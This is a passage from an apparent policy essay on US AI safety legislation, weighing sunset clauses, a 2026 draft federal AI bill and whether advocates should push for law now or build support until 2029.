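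Some laws with expiry dates have lapsed despite broad support. The 1994 ban on many semiautomatic rifles expired after ten years, in 2004, without a repeal vote, although polls showed that most Americans wanted to keep it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about attacks, had bipartisan and industry support. It lapsed on September 30, 2025, during a budget fight, and Congress revived it in November for less than three months. The draft AI bill of June 2026 would extend it through fiscal 2035, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026).

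Sunsets do less harm when they apply to the parts of a law that are most burdensome or most likely to be wrong. A specific threshold could expire every three years while the office and its duty to publish stayed permanent. The same draft bill uses a sunset in this way for its override of state laws, as Kelley (2026) describes in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*.

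### Law now or support first?

Safety advocates disagree about whether to push for lasting law now. In *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*, published a month after the midterms, Arnold and Amdur (2026) call for Congress, not the states, to act decisively now. Others worry about settling for too little. One safety group complained that the June draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI, Roll Call reported.

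The policy researcher Anton Leicht argues for patience. Early rules are unpopular because their burdens are immediate, while their benefits arrive years later, if at all. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) argued that advocates had also damaged their credibility with early warnings about AI-designed pathogens that later evidence did not support, and that California's failed 2024 bill had left an organized opposition. Leicht would have used the first wave of interest to build, fund and codify testing institutes, whose advice would carry weight when the dangers became concrete. He accepts that this argument is less persuasive if AI could become catastrophic without warning.

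The American institute's troubles show that building an office is not enough, though Leicht did say that advocates should have written it into law. His later advice has a mixed record. *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This* warned against "poisoned" wins, including state laws and alliances with opponents of data centers. Yet California's 2025 law became a model for the federal draft. The warning about alliances still looks sound, because a member of Congress who won election by campaigning on electricity bills has no particular reason to defend a testing office.

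Whether to push for a law now or wait depends partly on how soon dangerous AI might arrive. Suppose a push now has a 40% chance of producing a law, and such a law has a 60% chance of lasting through the 2030s. Waiting until 2029 to build support raises those figures to 50% and 80%. Suppose also that a push now would use up the chance to try again later. Pushing now then gives a 40% chance of having a law in force if the danger comes before 2029 and a 24% chance if it comes later. Waiting gives no chance in the first case and a 40% chance in the second. Acting now is better if the chance of danger before 2029 exceeds about 29%. Erdil's estimate of 10–20% for very fast progress within three years would favor waiting, and Kokotajlo's estimate of more than 50% would favor acting.

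The assumption that an early push spoils a later one matters just as much. If that assumption is wrong, advocates should try now and, if they fail, try again. California's failed 2024 bill did create opponents, but the state passed a milder bill the next year.

The election results have also narrowed the dispute. From January 2027 Democrats will control Congress and Trump will still hold the veto, so almost any AI law passed before 2029 will need support from both parties. Waiting until one party controls both Congress and the presidency might produce a stronger law, but it would be the kind of law the other party later cuts, as Republicans did with the Inflation Reduction Act.

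Whittlestone would pursue several paths at once. She suggests looking for policies that also serve other goals, such as preparing for AI-enabled attacks on infrastructure, as long as advocates are honest about their reasons. She also wants them to draft rules that have no chance of passing today, so the text is ready if an accident or a startling new AI ability makes governments interested. Drafting early takes little effort and makes sense on any forecast. It also gives drafters time to think about vacancies, reserves and thresholds, which legislators hurrying to act after an accident would probably forget.
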